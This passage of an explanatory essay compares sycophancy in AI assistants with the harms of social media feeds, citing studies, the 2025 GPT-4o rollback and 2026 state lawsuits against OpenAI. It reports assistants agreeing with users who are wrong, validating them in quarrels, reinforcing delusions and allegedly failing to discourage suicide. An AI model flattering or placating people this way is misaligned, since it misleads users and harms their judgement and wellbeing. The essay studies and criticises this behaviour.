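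It was also about as easy a case as a developer could hope for. The change was sudden, so users could compare the assistant with the previous week's version, and the old version was ready to restore. If the same shift had happened in small steps over a year, few people would have had anything to compare it with. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written soon afterwards, adds that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions well before the update. The update made this problem much worse, but the rollback only returned it to its earlier level.

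### How much sycophancy remained

Several months later, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post selected. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

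Sycophancy persisted in 2026, but a few lines of instructions removed much of it in one model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different standing instructions and ran it through published tests. On one test, the model agreed with the view a user had stated 71.7% of the time with no special instructions, and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. On another, in which a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first instructions raised the share of correct answers from 59.6% to 81.9%.

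Naveed and Fain then let people use the different versions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day week, and in another, 198 people wrote emails with the assistant's feedback. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. A company that tracked user ratings would have a reason to leave those lines out.

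Tests found that sycophancy was still substantial 18 months after OpenAI's promises. Because the tests differed and were run on different models, they can't show whether it has risen or fallen since 2025.

### What it does to people

In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic assistant or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, the sycophantic assistant's users rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Nobody knows who was at fault in those quarrels, so the extra certainty may not always have been a mistake. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they went on to apologise.

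Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic assistant reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent as much time with other people. In a separate test of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other side of a quarrel more, which is somewhat at odds with Cheng's result. When another group was offered three unlabelled assistants (sycophantic, neutral and challenging), 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

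The evidence on policy opinions and practical work is more reassuring. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their minds or in how good their finished emails were. But each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The best evidence on dependence and loneliness is the four-week British trial. Warmer versions of the assistant made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more eager to seek AI companionship later. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Emotional health did not differ, and the margin of error excludes an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations, which is smaller than the gain from six weeks off Facebook in the 2020 trial. The participants were ordinary adults who talked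 for 5 to 10 minutes a day, so the result is weak evidence about a lonely 15-year-old who talks for three hours.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or voice. Those who used it longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, and every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused the loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, links sustained use of Character.AI, a companion app, to lower well-being about a year later. It can't establish cause either, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users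 answered the second survey.

The AI case is clearly better than the social media case in one respect. OpenAI registered the trial's questions in advance and published the unflattering result with a university, while Meta stopped Project Mercury after the pilot.

### Feature by feature

The two cases share the features in the first four rows of the table, and differ in the rest.

| Feature | Social media feeds | AI assistants |
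|---|---|---|
| Harm | Small average effects, perhaps large for a few | Small average effects, perhaps large for a few |
| Records of use | Held by the platform | Held by the developer |
| Revenue | Advertising, which grows with time spent | Subscriptions, which need people to come back |
| Causation | Disputed for a decade | Disputed |
| Evidence of one failure | Other people's posts, in an order nobody saved | The assistant's own words, in full |
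| Pace of change | Weights change in hours, the objective rarely | Five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year |
| Outside testing | Difficult, since each feed depends on the user's history | Easy on a new account |
| Cost of leaving | Losing touch with friends | Low |
| Law | Slow to take an interest | Already active |

A company that sells AI subscriptions has less reason than Instagram to lengthen sessions, because subscribers pay the same however long they chat and each answer adds to its computing bill. But subscribers have to renew, and people in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the assistant that agreed with them. A developer that sold advertising in its assistant would have incentives closer to Instagram's.

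Users may not be much help in noticing the problem. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research that people are unlikely to recognise sycophancy when it happens to them. Rapid updates let a developer fix a fault quickly, but they also make studies go out of date. ChatGPT's users had moved on to newer models long before anyone could have followed the people in the MIT trial for several years.

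### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also describe sycophancy as a way to increase engagement and dependence, and accuse the company of taking children's data without proper consent. The suits against Meta made similar charges about both. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

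OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate that version. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

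Politics is also involved. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Texas sued separately on 23 October, asking a court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to appoint an evaluator who would have to approve each new model. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that the state's attorney general was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. Texas has taken no action over Grok's sexualised images.

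Lawsuits have still come much sooner than they did for social media. Instagram was 13 years old when dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, was not quite four at the time of the October 2026 suits. The states' joint suit against Meta came 25 months after the Facebook Files, while the October 2026 suits came less than 18 months after the GPT-4o episode. Florida had already sued OpenAI that June.

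Private lawyers had sued first. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven earlier suits in California by the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year of Legal Battles* describes one family's suit after a teenager, Adam Raine, killed himself in April 2025, having allegedly discussed the plan at length with ChatGPT.

An early suit does not guarantee an early correction. The Meta case took 34 months from filing to consent judgment, and at that pace the eight states would get a result in August 2029. So far no court has ordered OpenAI to change anything. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens while lawsuits were pending, as Meta did with Instagram's Teen Accounts, and neither launch changed the product for adults.

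### The case that the comparison misleads

The first argument against using social media as a guide to AI assistants is that an assistant's behaviour is easier to observe. Outsiders struggle to reconstruct what Instagram showed a particular girl, but any researcher can send the same 2,000 questions to 11 assistants and count the flattering answers, so the public need not wait for a whistleblower. When an assistant does serious harm, the victim's family may have the transcript, and the company's own software produced the assistant's side of it. That makes it harder for the company to blame other users, and probably weakens the Section 230 defence that long protected platforms.

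System-level effects should also matter less than they do for social media. A person's conversation with ChatGPT hardly depends on what her friends' assistants tell them, so an ordinary randomised trial can measure most of the effect. She can also switch to a rival without losing touch with her friends. If Kirk is right that people come to like more businesslike assistants over a few weeks, companies also have a commercial reason to fix the problem.

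The mechanism may be weaker too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements of the kind that developers train on. In the collection with the largest gap, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the smallest gap, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. On this evidence, people who rate answers do not generally want flattery, and an assistant trained on their ratings will not necessarily learn it.

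Most of the team worked for Meta, which has an interest in defending its own assistant. The finding still deserves weight, and the team included Smitha Milli, who led the Twitter study of engagement and hostile posts. But it does not hold for every kind of rating. The collection most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers to their own questions. When the user's moral claim was wrong, voters there favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points.

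The same research also weakens the argument from visibility. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Assistants increasingly remember their users, so tests on a new account will understate how much inappropriate agreement regular users get, just as audits of YouTube with no watch history understated what regular viewers saw.

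Measurement was only part of the problem with social media, as Facebook's slow response to its own findings on the 2018 ranking showed. Researchers have been able to measure sycophancy in public for years, and a few lines of instructions reduce it, yet the default model tested in 2026 still gave way to a persistent user on many questions. The advantages of assistants should make detection much faster. It is less clear whether they shorten the delay between finding a problem and acting on it, except when the failure is as obvious as it was in April 2025.

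### What to look for

Repeated tests would be the most useful evidence. If default assistants, tested with a realistic user profile and memory, agree with mistaken users less each year through 2029, and developers achieve this without a court order, the early-correction claim will have held up in a fair test on a diffuse harm. If scores stay flat while the models improve at everything else, developers will appear to have chosen not to fix the problem.

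The lawsuits may reveal when staff raised concerns and when companies acted on them. If documents show that staff warned about dependence in 2023 and that executives refused a fix because it lost users, the pattern would closely match Facebook's. Evidence that warnings led to changes within a few months would weigh strongly against that comparison, even if the warnings were embarrassing.

It would also be telling if a developer released a model that had worse thumbs ratings and fewer return visits than its predecessor, but that users judged better months later. Facebook had a feed that users considered better, but approved only a version that did not reduce visits.

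The harm could turn out to be slight. A year-long trial that included a group using no chatbot, and enough teenagers and heavy users to study separately, could find effects near zero in every group. Slow correction would then have done little damage, and the lawsuits would be about rare disasters, which are comparatively easy to trace through transcripts. If the heavy users got worse, the next thing to check would be the terms of the settlements. Curfews and age checks would follow the social media pattern, while terms on how much users' approval counts in training would go further than what American states got from Meta.
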